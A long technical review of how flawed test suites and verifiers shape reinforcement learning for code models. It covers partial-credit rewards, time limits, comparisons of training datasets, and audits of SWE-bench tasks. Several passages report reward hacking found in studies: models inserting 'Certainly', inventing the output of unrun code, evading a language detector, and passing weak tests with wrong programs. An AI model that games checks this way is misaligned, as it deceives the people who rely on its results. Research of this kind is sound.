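A test suite makes the same errors every time, which changes the outcome of training. Suppose eight rollouts for the largest-block problem contain two correct programs, three that start at 0 and three that take quadratic time. The suite has a large input but no list of negative values, so it accepts five programs and rejects the three slow ones. Half of the wrong programs pass, so $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and $J = 0.5$. If the suite instead accepted a random half of the wrong programs each time, correct programs would earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0.5, and the model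 would gradually learn to write correct programs.

The real suite gives the correct programs and the three faulty programs that start at 0 the same advantage, +0.77. The slow programs get −1.29 and gradually disappear. If the other two kinds grow in proportion, the model ends up writing two correct programs for every three faulty ones. Every rollout then passes, so the training reward is 1 and no group produces an update, even though only 40% of the programs are correct.

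In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such outcomes. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can always compute the true answer, and built particular flaws into the verifier. With a sound verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a flaw that rejected correct answers in a common format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay. Qwen3-1.7B started to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B confused the language detector by repeating English words. Models can still learn despite false negatives when there is another way to write a correct answer. For instance, a Python program that is too slow may pass if it reads the input faster. But when a test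 has the wrong expected output, no correct program can pass, so the model can't learn anything useful from it.

Flaws that let wrong answers pass did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to the true value, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model put that word at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy again levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for that run, compared with 85.6% for a sound verifier.

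To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$ as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

where $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the pattern and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that a sound verifier would give rollout $i$. The value is positive if answers with the pattern are better than average. Rewarding a common pattern with a positive value tends to stall training, while rewarding a common pattern with a negative value makes performance collapse. A rare pattern with a negative value tends to die out before the model learns to exploit it.

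The verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how well the trained models perform. When the team halved the range of accepted answers to cover only values on one side of the true one, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse. They apparently learned from the one-sided range to overestimate or underestimate.

These experiments use arithmetic and invented flaws, and Egashira and colleagues leave code generation to future work. Weak tests do not always have such effects. In Gupta and Joshi's run on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tasks by only 0.2. The number of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. The mistakes those tests missed may have been too specific to each task to become habits. By contrast, a model can learn to start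 a maximum at 0 or try every possibility across many problems.

The corrections for random errors offer little protection here. Cai and colleagues show that when errors depend on what an answer contains, the update gains an extra term, the covariance between the verdict and the direction of the update, so the model still moves towards whatever the verifier wrongly favours. In one test they made the false negative rate depend on the answer's format, 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training ended at 17.6%, below the starting point of 20.3%, while the two corrections reached 31.2% and 31.9%. These results are encouraging, but two answers with the same mistake could still get different verdicts in this test, so no particular mistake passed every time.

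Wrong reference answers are a harder case. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes them from faults in the checking program and considers them more persistent, because engineers can often repair a checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed when the wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rate. Expected outputs chosen by a vote among model-written programs carry the same risk.

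Occasional use of a better verifier may help more. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their flawed verifier and a sound one. When they used the sound verifier once every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required it every second step. Someone training a model on code could try something similar by running a short test suite at most steps and a long one at every tenth. If the long suite takes ten times as much compute, checking would take 1.9 times as much on average as with the short suite alone. Nobody has shown that this works for code, and it can only help with mistakes that the long suite catches.

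### Full marks or partial credit

An all-or-nothing reward gives a program that passes 39 of 40 tests the same score as one that doesn't compile. It provides no training signal when every rollout fails at least one test, and one faulty test can deny every correct program its reward. Partial credit reduces both problems.

Zhang and colleagues use a stepwise reward in RobustTests. A program gets 1.1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and otherwise one-tenth of the share it passes. A program that passes 39 of 40 tests therefore earns 0.0975. The paper gives the condition for 1.1 as the number of passed tests being equal to 1, but this must refer to the share. Read literally, the formula would give 1.1 to a program that passes a single test and 0.1 to one that passes all 40.

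The next table compares this scheme with the other two for a group of eight programs, of which one passes all 40 tests, one passes 39, and six pass 10 each.

| Tests passed | All-or-nothing | Share of tests passed | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +2.65 | +1.77 | +2.64 |
| 39 | −0.38 | +1.69 | −0.20 |
| 10 | −0.38 | −0.58 | −0.41 |

*X-Coder* uses the share of tests passed as the reward, which gives the correct program and the one with a bug almost the same reward. The stepwise reward keeps a large gap between them and still gives more for passing 39 tests than for passing 10.

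If no program passes every test, however, partial credit can have the same effect as a correct answer. Suppose one rollout passes 30 tests and seven pass 20. Their stepwise rewards are 0.075 and 0.05, a tiny difference, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is equally tiny. The best rollout gets +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same as if it had been the only correct program. That may be why the exact choice of one-tenth hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with any factor from 0.05 to 0.20, and clearly worse ones with a factor of 0.

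Whether that force is useful depends on why the programs failed. If six correct programs fail one faulty test and two poor ones fail twenty, an all-or-nothing reward gives no update, while the stepwise reward gives the correct programs an advantage of +0.58 and the poor ones −1.73. The stepwise reward was designed for this case, since some invalid tests remain in RobustTests even after filtering. On LiveCodeBench, it gained 0.6 points over an all-or-nothing reward with filtered tests and 1.2 points without the filter. The larger gain without the filter fits this explanation, although both gains are small. The stepwise reward doesn't help if a wrong program passes the faulty test. In the earlier example of the illegal empty list, which two faulty programs pass and six correct ones fail, both rewards give the same advantages.

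With partial credit, the opposite danger is that the model learns to solve only the easy cases. If 35 of the 40 tests for the largest-block problem are small, the quadratic program passes 87.5% of the tests. A program with the right method but an error in reading the input may pass none. Partial credit then steers the model towards trying every possibility, even though the other program needs only one correction. On a problem whose answers are split evenly between YES and NO, a program that always prints YES passes half the tests.

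The share of tests passed therefore depends on how many tests of each kind the builder included. Giving each kind equal weight would help. If small lists, negative lists, long lists and large totals each counted for a quarter, the quadratic program would earn 75% instead of 87.5%. When the builder trusts the tests, all-or-nothing is the safer choice, because it never rewards a program that fails a test. Partial credit makes more sense for generated tests that are known to contain errors, especially if most of the reward is reserved for passing every test.

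### Time limits

A time limit is part of the verifier, just as the expected outputs are, but it rejects slow programs only if the test inputs are large enough. In the problems that Chambon and colleagues used for training, 95% of the original tests took less than 0.145 seconds. A program 20 times slower than the 0.088-second average would still finish in about 1.8 seconds, within a two-second limit.

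The remedy is to use larger inputs rather than a tighter limit, because larger inputs widen the gap in running time between fast and slow methods. On 200,000 values, any limit between one and ten seconds separates the correct largest-block program from the quadratic one, even on a busy machine. With a tighter limit on small inputs, the runs are so short that a delay of a few hundredths of a second can decide the result. If a correct program meets the limit 95% of the time on each of ten tests, and the delays are independent, it passes all ten in about 60% of attempts.

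Timing matters more when the reward depends on speed, as in the experiments by Chambon and colleagues. They measured an average shift of 41.2 percentage points on the training machines, so a program that beat 70% of the human solutions in one run might beat only 29% in the next. This doesn't mean that 41% of pass-or-fail verdicts would change, because most programs' running times are nowhere near a sensible time limit. But a reward based on these ranks would mostly reflect how busy the machine was.

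The team could not correct the local measurements afterwards. It tried to predict times on isolated machines from the local times, using 36,660 pairs, but the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Even on the separate cluster it used instead, speeds drifted over time, and the rank correlation between stored and fresh measurements was only 0.54. Correcting for the drift raised the correlation to 0.96. A program's score then varied by about 3 points between repeated runs, while strong and weak programs differed by 47 points.

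A reward for speed can also reduce correctness, because a program that skips part of the work runs faster. When Chambon and colleagues simply rewarded shorter running times, the share of correct programs fell by 2% to 4%. One remedy they tested is a gate, which gives a program credit for speed only if it passes every correctness test. A gate makes rewards rarer, and if the speed requirement is too strict for the model, every rollout in a group gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

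## What training runs show about test quality

To check whether better tests produce better models, several teams have trained the same model with different test suites and compared the results. Most found that better tests help, raising LiveCodeBench scores by between less than one point and more than seven. But some of these comparisons also changed the problems, and few of the gains are large enough to rule out chance.

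### Training on deliberately bad tests

Chen and colleagues examined the two kinds of verifier error separately while training their AceReason models. To produce false negatives, they added problems whose tests they could not verify, or whose official solution failed some tests. Accuracy on the evaluation problems levelled off early.

They looked for false positives in the training set of DeepCoder, an open project that had trained a 14-billion-parameter model on contest problems. They found wrong programs that passed all of DeepCoder's tests for a problem but failed the official ones. After they added unfiltered problems from such sources, accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly about midway through training.

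Their explanations for these results are hypotheses. Faulty tests may teach a model to abandon correct algorithms that it needs for similar problems. Weak tests may teach it to write programs that skip special cases or try every possibility, and these programs fail strong tests. A simple check of the second explanation would be to compare the number of failed programs that ran out of time before the drop with the number after it.

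The experiments also changed the mix of problems, because the faulty tests belonged to different programming problems. Deleting the largest tests from the existing problems would have avoided this. A sudden drop in a single run can also have causes unrelated to tests. In early experiments by the same team, the variety of the model's answers collapsed after about 100 steps when the team made two or four updates per batch of rollouts instead of one.

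DeepCoder's own model is a reason to doubt that weak tests always do such damage. It scores 57.9% on version 5 of LiveCodeBench, up from 53.1% for the model it started from. AceReason-14B started from the same model and reached 61.1%, but its training included mathematics, so better tests can't explain the whole difference.

### New tests for old problems

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on CodeContests and on CodeContests+. They first fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning, then used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every rollout has the same reward. A program earned +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. The scores below are averages over 15 answers to each LiveCodeBench problem from August 2024 to February 2025.

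| Difficulty | CodeContests | CodeContests+ | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1.1 |

The average gain over the three levels is about 1.5 points. If each level has around 100 problems, random variation in the sampled answers gives that average a standard error of up to 0.8 points. So the gain is probably real for these two models, but another pair of training runs might not reproduce it.

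The paper is also unclear about whether both runs used the same problems. One passage says they did, but another says the training compared the original CodeContests with a subset of CodeContests+, filtered to problems whose new tests had a TPR and a TNR of at least 0.9. If only CodeContests+ was filtered, the other model's training data included thousands of problems whose tests reject almost every program. DAPO skips a group when every rollout fails, so those problems would mostly have wasted computation rather than taught the model something false.

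Even if both runs used the filtered subset, that subset favoured the new tests, because the team had selected problems on which those tests worked well. A third run, with the old tests on problems chosen without regard to either suite, would help separate the effect of the tests from that of the selection. The distinction matters less to someone choosing a dataset, since CodeContests+ includes the error rates needed to apply the same filter.

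Cai, Zhu and colleagues report a much larger effect on a smaller model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to Codeforces problems, then trained it with GRPO on each of six datasets, using the same settings and 4 rollouts per problem. The table gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench. Its second column is Youden's index, TPR + TNR − 1, calculated from the rates the team measured on archived submissions.

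| Training data | TPR + TNR − 1 | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 25.05% | 58.91% | 13.33% | 0.61% |
| HardTests | 0.57 | 26.54% | 62.61% | 14.09% | 0.46% |
| CodeContests | 0.67 | 27.10% | 64.66% | 13.55% | 0.77% |
| CodeContests+ 1x | 0.72 | 26.52% | 65.08% | 12.19% | 0.10% |
| CodeContests+ 5x | 0.73 | 29.61% | 64.37% | 19.93% | 1.17% |
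| CodeContests+ 3x | 0.74 | 29.17% | 67.52% | 16.42% | 0.77% |
| CodeContests-O | 0.80 | 34.57% | 70.42% | 26.56% | 2.45% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 9.52 points over the starting model, which includes any gain that reinforcement learning would have produced with other tests. Training on the original CodeContests added 2.05 points. Training on CodeContests-O added 7.47 points more than that, and 4.96 points more than training on CodeContests+ 5x.

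The starting model was weak for its size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version that Alibaba trained to follow instructions, scores 29.33% without any of this training, and only two of the six trained models beat it. Its lead over the starting model is especially large on medium problems, at 23.98% against 13.33%. On hard problems, it scores 2.70%, higher than any model in the table. Some of what CodeContests-O added may therefore be ability that ordinary instruction training also brings out.

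### Does a suite's accuracy predict the result?

The scores in the table broadly rise with Youden's index, with a correlation of 0.78 across the six datasets. Without CodeContests-O, the correlation falls to 0.66. If scores and index were unrelated, five datasets would still show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, more than a fifth of the time. The clearest exception to the trend is CodeContests+ 1x. Its index is 0.05 higher than that of the original CodeContests, but the model trained on it scored 0.58 points lower.

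The HardTests index of 0.57 depends on the disputed TPR of 68%. If missing checkers or a slow sandbox caused the low rate, it is a poor measure of the tests themselves. But the same fault may also have affected the rewards during training, in which case the index would describe this run correctly and still understate the quality of HardTests.

Other differences between the runs could produce the same pattern. HardTests is a different collection of problems, and the paper doesn't specify that every run used the same problems. The team calculated the index from programs written by people, but the training runs rewarded programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model. An average index also hides any common bug that a suite always misses.

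The three versions of CodeContests+ make a fairer comparison, because they use the same problems and generators and differ only in the number of tests. Going from 1x to 5x raised TNR by 3.3 points, lowered TPR by 1.8 points and raised the model's overall score by 3.1 points. On medium problems, the score rose at each step, from 12.2% to 16.4% to 19.9%. This fits the formula for random errors, which predicts that false positives do more harm than false negatives when a model fails most problems. However, there were only three runs, and on easy problems the model trained on the 5x version scored lower than the other two.

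A stronger experiment would start from one good test suite and weaken it by known amounts, for example by removing its large inputs or reversing a few expected outputs. The problems would stay the same, and the index would change for a known reason.

### When different suites give nearly the same result

Zhang and colleagues compared some of the same methods on a much stronger model, Qwen3-32B, and found far smaller differences. All their runs used GRPO on the same roughly 3,300 problems, with 8 rollouts and about 40 tests per problem.

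| Tests | Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests method | All-or-nothing | 65.25% | 35.65% |
| CodeContests+ | All-or-nothing | 65.41% | 35.56% |
| Written directly by a language model | All-or-nothing | 65.75% | 35.41% |
| CodeContests-O | All-or-nothing | 66.21% | 36.43% |
| RobustTests | All-or-nothing | 67.84% | 38.47% |
| RobustTests | Partial credit | 68.39% | 38.50% |

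With the same reward, RobustTests leads the other four suites by 1.6 to 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench, and those four lie within one point of each other. The paper's claimed gain of about 3 points compares the last row with the first four, which used a different reward. CodeContests-O beats CodeContests+ by 0.8 points here, compared with about 5 points on the 7-billion-parameter model.

The choice of problems probably explains much of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues kept only problems that Qwen3-32B solved in roughly 20% to 90% of ten attempts, and test quality matters less when many rollouts are correct. Suppose two test suites both accept 90% of correct programs, but one rejects 86% of wrong programs and the other rejects 91%. If half of the rollouts are correct, 87% of the programs accepted by the first suite are correct, compared with 91% for the second. If only 5% of the rollouts are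 correct, those figures fall to 25% and 34%. The 7-billion-parameter model solved few medium problems and almost no hard ones, so such low shares of correct rollouts were probably far more common in its training.

The selection also removed the worst test suites, those that rejected every program, because the team measured pass rates with the CodeContests+ tests and excluded problems with a pass rate of zero. The limit of 40 tests removed the advantage CodeContests+ gets from its larger versions. The team built the HardTests-style and directly written tests itself, for the same problems. Even the direct method checks and revises its tests against a reference solution, so it was a stronger alternative than its name suggests.

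Qwen3-32B may also have had little left to learn from these problems. The main results don't include its score before training, so they don't show whether the four similar runs all improved the model by the same amount or all left it almost unchanged.

The most useful evidence comes from runs in which the team removed parts of RobustTests, always with the all-or-nothing reward:

| Version of RobustTests | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
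|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.84% | 38.47% |
| No new tests, but a varied selection of old ones | 66.91% | 36.41% |
| New tests, but no selection for variety | 66.82% | 36.23% |
| No validator | 66.02% | 35.91% |
| Neither new tests nor selection | 65.41% | 35.56% |

Choosing a more varied set of 40 existing tests raised the LiveCodeBench score by 1.5 points, more than the 0.8 points gained by switching to CodeContests-O. A builder who has a collection of wrong programs can therefore try reselecting old tests before creating new ones. Removing the validator lowered the score by 1.8 points, which suggests that illegal tests do harm when a program has to pass every test. These differences are small, but the five versions rank in the same order by Codeforces score.

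### TACO's tests on the same small model

In one of the better-matched comparisons, He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests, and changed only the tests. They then had the model write C++ programs for 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training tests | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.48% | 56.19% |
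| TACO | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

The model trained with HardTests scored 2.5 points higher on single attempts and 7.6 points higher with ten attempts. The 7.6-point difference means it solved 68 of the 105 problems at least once, instead of 60. But on single attempts it gained only 0.9 points over the untrained model, the equivalent of one problem.

For both runs, the team evaluated the checkpoint with the highest validation reward in the first 100 steps. The HardTests run also had higher validation rewards for most of training, which the paper takes as a sign of better training. If each run measured this reward with its own tests, the comparison means little, because TACO's tests reject more correct programs and so give the same model lower rewards.

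A second experiment by the same team suggests roughly how much such scores vary by chance. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own answers to 4,989 problems, with one answer per problem, instead of using reinforcement learning. The version trained on answers that had passed the HardTests suite scored 36.00% on a single attempt, the version trained on answers that had failed scored 34.00%, and the version trained on randomly chosen answers scored 32.75%. All three scored below the original model's 38.48%.

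Training on passing answers gave the best of the three results, as expected. But training on a random selection did worse than training on only failed answers, which correctness can't easily explain, since the random selection must have contained some correct programs. The gap of 1.25 points is just over one problem, so it is probably chance. The gain of 0.9 points from reinforcement learning is even smaller.

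In Klear-CodeTest, by contrast, Fu and colleagues found that training with TACO's tests helped the same model considerably. They let Qwen3-4B reason at length, up to about 32,000 tokens, and trained it using DAPO with 16 rollouts per problem. Each problem had 16 tests, either from the existing data or from their own generators. These are the LiveCodeBench scores after 65 steps:

| Training tests | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
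|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1% | 95.7% | 66.9% | 21.5% |
| TACO | 57.3% | 98.5% | 69.7% | 26.0% |
| Klear-CodeTest | 59.1% | 98.6% | 72.3% | 27.5% |

In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, training with TACO's tests was enough for 3.2 of the 5.0 points gained, whereas in the experiment by He and colleagues it lowered the score by 1.5 points. One likely reason for the difference is that Fu and colleagues first removed every problem whose tests the model never passed, which would have eliminated the test suites that reject every solution. Longer reasoning and larger groups of rollouts may also have helped.

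The same filter could account for part of the 1.8-point difference between the two suites, because it may have selected different problems for each group. The team measured pass rates separately with each set of tests and then kept 3,000 problems per group. A problem that the model can't solve may look solvable if its tests are weak, and such problems would have entered the TACO group more easily.

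Scores from different studies also can't go in one ranking, because the programming language, the selection of problems and the evaluation settings all affect the result. The two teams' starting scores for Qwen3-4B were 38.5% and 54.1%, even though both used version 5 of LiveCodeBench.

*CodeHacker* reports that its tests, which target bugs in particular programs, also improved LiveCodeBench scores when used for reinforcement learning. This matches the general direction of the other results.

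### Improvement without informative rewards

A higher score after training does not prove that the rewards were accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was rewarded at random. Its score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, often gained nothing from such rewards.

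Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. The paper points to this Qwen model's tendency to work through mathematics problems by writing Python code without running it. The model is more accurate when it writes such code, and the share of answers that include it rose from 65% to more than 90% during training, even with random rewards.

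The paper attributes this drift to clipping. With a limit of 20% per update, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% before clipping takes effect, whereas a token at 85% can rise to 100%. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and the model moves towards what it already does most, which raises its score if that behaviour happens to produce better answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest word for word more than half the time, while a Llama model almost never could. On newly generated arithmetic problems, accurate rewards improved the model steadily, but random rewards did not. The two explanations are compatible, since training could bring out both a useful habit and memorised answers.

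Neither explanation applies directly to contest programming. Weak tests differ from random rewards because they consistently reward particular wrong programs. Chen and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect and can't explain the AceReason results.

Their results show, however, that a LiveCodeBench score can rise substantially without any programming tests in training. Mathematics training alone raised their 7-billion-parameter model from 37.6% to 44.4% on version 5 and their 14-billion-parameter model from 53.1% to 58.6%. The rewards in that stage were meaningful, but they came from comparing mathematics answers. The programming stage that followed added 7.4 points to the smaller model's score and 2.5 to the larger one's.

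A difference in results between training runs that use different test suites is therefore better evidence of test quality than a gain over the starting model. None of the comparisons above includes a run with random rewards, which would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on accurate tests.

### How much of the difference could be chance

These studies report their main results without confidence intervals or repeated training runs. Wang and colleagues averaged over many answers, which reduces the randomness from sampling a finished model but doesn't show how different the model would have been if they had retrained it with another random seed.

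As a rough estimate, suppose two runs with the same tests typically differ by 20 percentage points, in either direction, in their success rate on any one problem. Their overall scores would then typically differ by about $20/\sqrt{300} \approx 1.2$ points over 300 problems and about 2.0 points over 105. Real runs may vary more, since a run can also do better or worse across all problems at once.

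By that measure, chance is unlikely to explain the 7.5-point lead of CodeContests-O over CodeContests on Qwen2.5-7B. It could easily explain the 1.8-point lead of Klear-CodeTest over TACO, or the differences between the four similar suites on Qwen3-32B. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, a team would need about seven runs with each suite to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points. That is feasible with a 4-billion-parameter model but expensive with a 32-billion-parameter one.

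The studies agree more than chance would predict, but almost every winning suite belongs to the team that ran the comparison. Teams rarely publish a new dataset that does worse than the old one, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues' ranking of the older suites is an exception, because they had built none of them. They ranked CodeContests-O above CodeContests+, and CodeContests+ above the HardTests method. Cai, Zhu and colleagues had found the same order with the 3x and 5x versions, but the gaps in Zhang and colleagues' ranking were only 0.8 and 0.2 points.

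All the models in these comparisons also belong to the Qwen family, including the AceReason models, which began as Qwen models fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1. This is a serious gap because Qwen and Llama responded so differently to random rewards. Similarly, only the Llama model collapsed in the runs with reversed rewards that Gupta and Joshi describe. Bad tests might do much more damage to other models than these studies suggest.

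Ma and colleagues found that LiveCodeBench's tests also accept some wrong programs. A model that has learned to skip special cases may therefore get credit for the same wrong programs in training and in evaluation, and the benchmark would then understate the benefit of stricter tests. Teams that kept their models' answers could check this without retraining by submitting the LeetCode programs to LeetCode's own judge and running the AtCoder programs on the official tests.

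## Tests for repository tasks and models that exploit them

Most programmers work on existing projects rather than stand-alone programs like those written for contests. Repository tasks test and train models on that kind of work. A repository holds a project's code and history, often on GitHub. To make a task, a builder picks a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) and restores the code to its state just before the fix. The model reads the issue, searches and edits the files, and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code).

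The project's tests serve as the verifier. Issue tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. Regression tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. The developer who fixed the issue usually wrote the issue tests along with the fix, to confirm that this particular fix worked. Most dataset builders check only that the old code fails the tests and the original fix passes them. This shows that at least one patch can earn the reward, but other correct patches may still fail.

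### One issue and three patches

Suppose users of a photo program report that renaming an album to a name already in use deletes the other album, and they ask that the program reject the name instead. The developer makes the program raise a new error called `DuplicateAlbum`, and the issue test imports that name, which does not appear in the issue.

| Patch | Is it correct? | Test result |
|---|---|---|
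| Raises `DuplicateAlbum` | Yes | Passes |
| Raises Python's standard `ValueError` | Yes | Fails, because the name `DuplicateAlbum` doesn't exist |
| Raises `DuplicateAlbum` but ignores capital letters when comparing names | No, since users can no longer rename "holiday" to "Holiday" | Passes, because no test changes only the capitals |

A model can pass only by guessing the name or remembering the project's published code. The suite wrongly rejects the second patch, a false negative, and wrongly accepts the third, a false positive.

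### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI looked for such flaws in two evaluation sets, which developers use to compare finished models. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from Python projects. Before the set was released in 2024, three engineers reviewed each task, partly to remove unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team checked any problem they found.

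They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, read type hints, but the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that isn't named in the issue. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour not requested in the issue. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the original developer had fixed all three together. The other 7 had miscellaneous flaws.

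OpenAI summarises this by saying that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. The breakdown clearly supports this for 75 tasks, or 54% of those audited. Neither figure applies to the whole benchmark, because tasks with unfair tests are overrepresented among those that models fail. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified. That is still more than the 5% to 10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

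Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, independently checked all of SWE-bench Verified. They had two language models read each issue and its tests, and flagged a task only if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. This method flagged 89% of tasks known to have overly strict tests and 4% of tasks known to be sound. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

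Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the issue tests, and 61% passed. Looser tests also let more bad patches through, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of correct patches. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. This lower rate supports the judges' choice of which tests to flag.

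A smaller check found fewer unfair rejections. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked project maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues. The maintainers approved a patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 18%, and maintainers may reject a working patch because of its style. The result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, which is for much harder tasks.

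OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its 731 public tasks come with written requirements as well as the issue. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks after examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

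That estimate also counts misleading instructions and tests that accept incomplete work, so it is not the share of tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both could have missed flaws there. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 35% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro for overly strict tests alone, but they had no tasks from this benchmark that were known to be sound, so they could not measure false alarms.

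Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, responded with a revised version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the tasks. This is more than double OpenAI's estimate, but it includes 247 tasks whose main defect was in the grading software or the environment. In 156 tasks (21%), the tests contradicted the instructions or required something the instructions omitted.

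One of those tasks asked for a list of installed Mac applications. If an application's name was unreadable, the instructions told the program to use the application's folder name, such as Sample.app, but the test expected "Sample". No system had solved the original task, but all five reported in the paper solved it once the instructions mentioned removing ".app". On the revised benchmark, the best system solves 99.4% of the tasks. Memory can't easily explain why one added sentence made so much difference in the Mac task, although some models may remember the published fixes.

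### The same tests as training rewards

Training sets use the same method on a larger scale. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes more than 10,000 training environments built from real issues in nine programming languages. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) includes more than 120,000 additional tasks with statements generated from developers' descriptions of their changes. These sets are too large for anyone to review as closely as OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks.

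*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on such data. They audited SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 repository tasks. Two language models examined every condition in the issue tests and flagged any that might reject a correct patch. Coding agents then wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a fix that at least one model still rated reasonable after review.

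By this standard, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks they judged (55%) had tests that reject correct fixes. Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this figure covers easy tasks as well as hard ones. It may be somewhat high, because when two of the researchers checked 45 flagged conditions without seeing the models' verdicts, both agreed that the issue and the code left the detail open in only 33.

False positives were common too. Of 1,854 different patches that a 9-billion-parameter model had written and the tests had accepted, at least 26% were wrong. For another 37%, the two judges didn't agree that the patch was correct. The audit counted a patch as wrong only if it broke something that had worked before, so it missed incomplete fixes.

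A patch can also pass the tests without meeting maintainers' standards. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches written by AI systems from 2024 and 2025. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That estimate is adjusted for the fact that the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes. Some rejected patches behaved incorrectly, while others were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. A reward based on tests does not favour better style.

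### Why filtering by pass rate leaves the worst errors

A common way to clean training data is to remove tasks that the model never solves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 74% of such tasks in their training sample had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. This therefore looks like an efficient way to remove such tests.

However, tasks on which every rollout fails produce no update, so unfair tests affect the model more when it sometimes passes them. Tasks with such tests made up 17% of the sample and about a fifth of the groups that produced an update. A filter that removes unsolved tasks keeps all of these tasks.

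In one example from the data-analysis library pandas, the issue calls for a warning when someone uses an outdated kind of input, but does not specify the wording. The hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original fix. In one group of eight rollouts, every patch added a warning. Two used that sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. The update therefore rewards the model for guessing or recalling the sentence.

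To test whether such errors affect the finished model, the team trained the 9-billion-parameter model on several sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets had the same mix of difficulty. Each score is the share of new tasks the model solved in one attempt, averaged over three training runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
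| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with unsolved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
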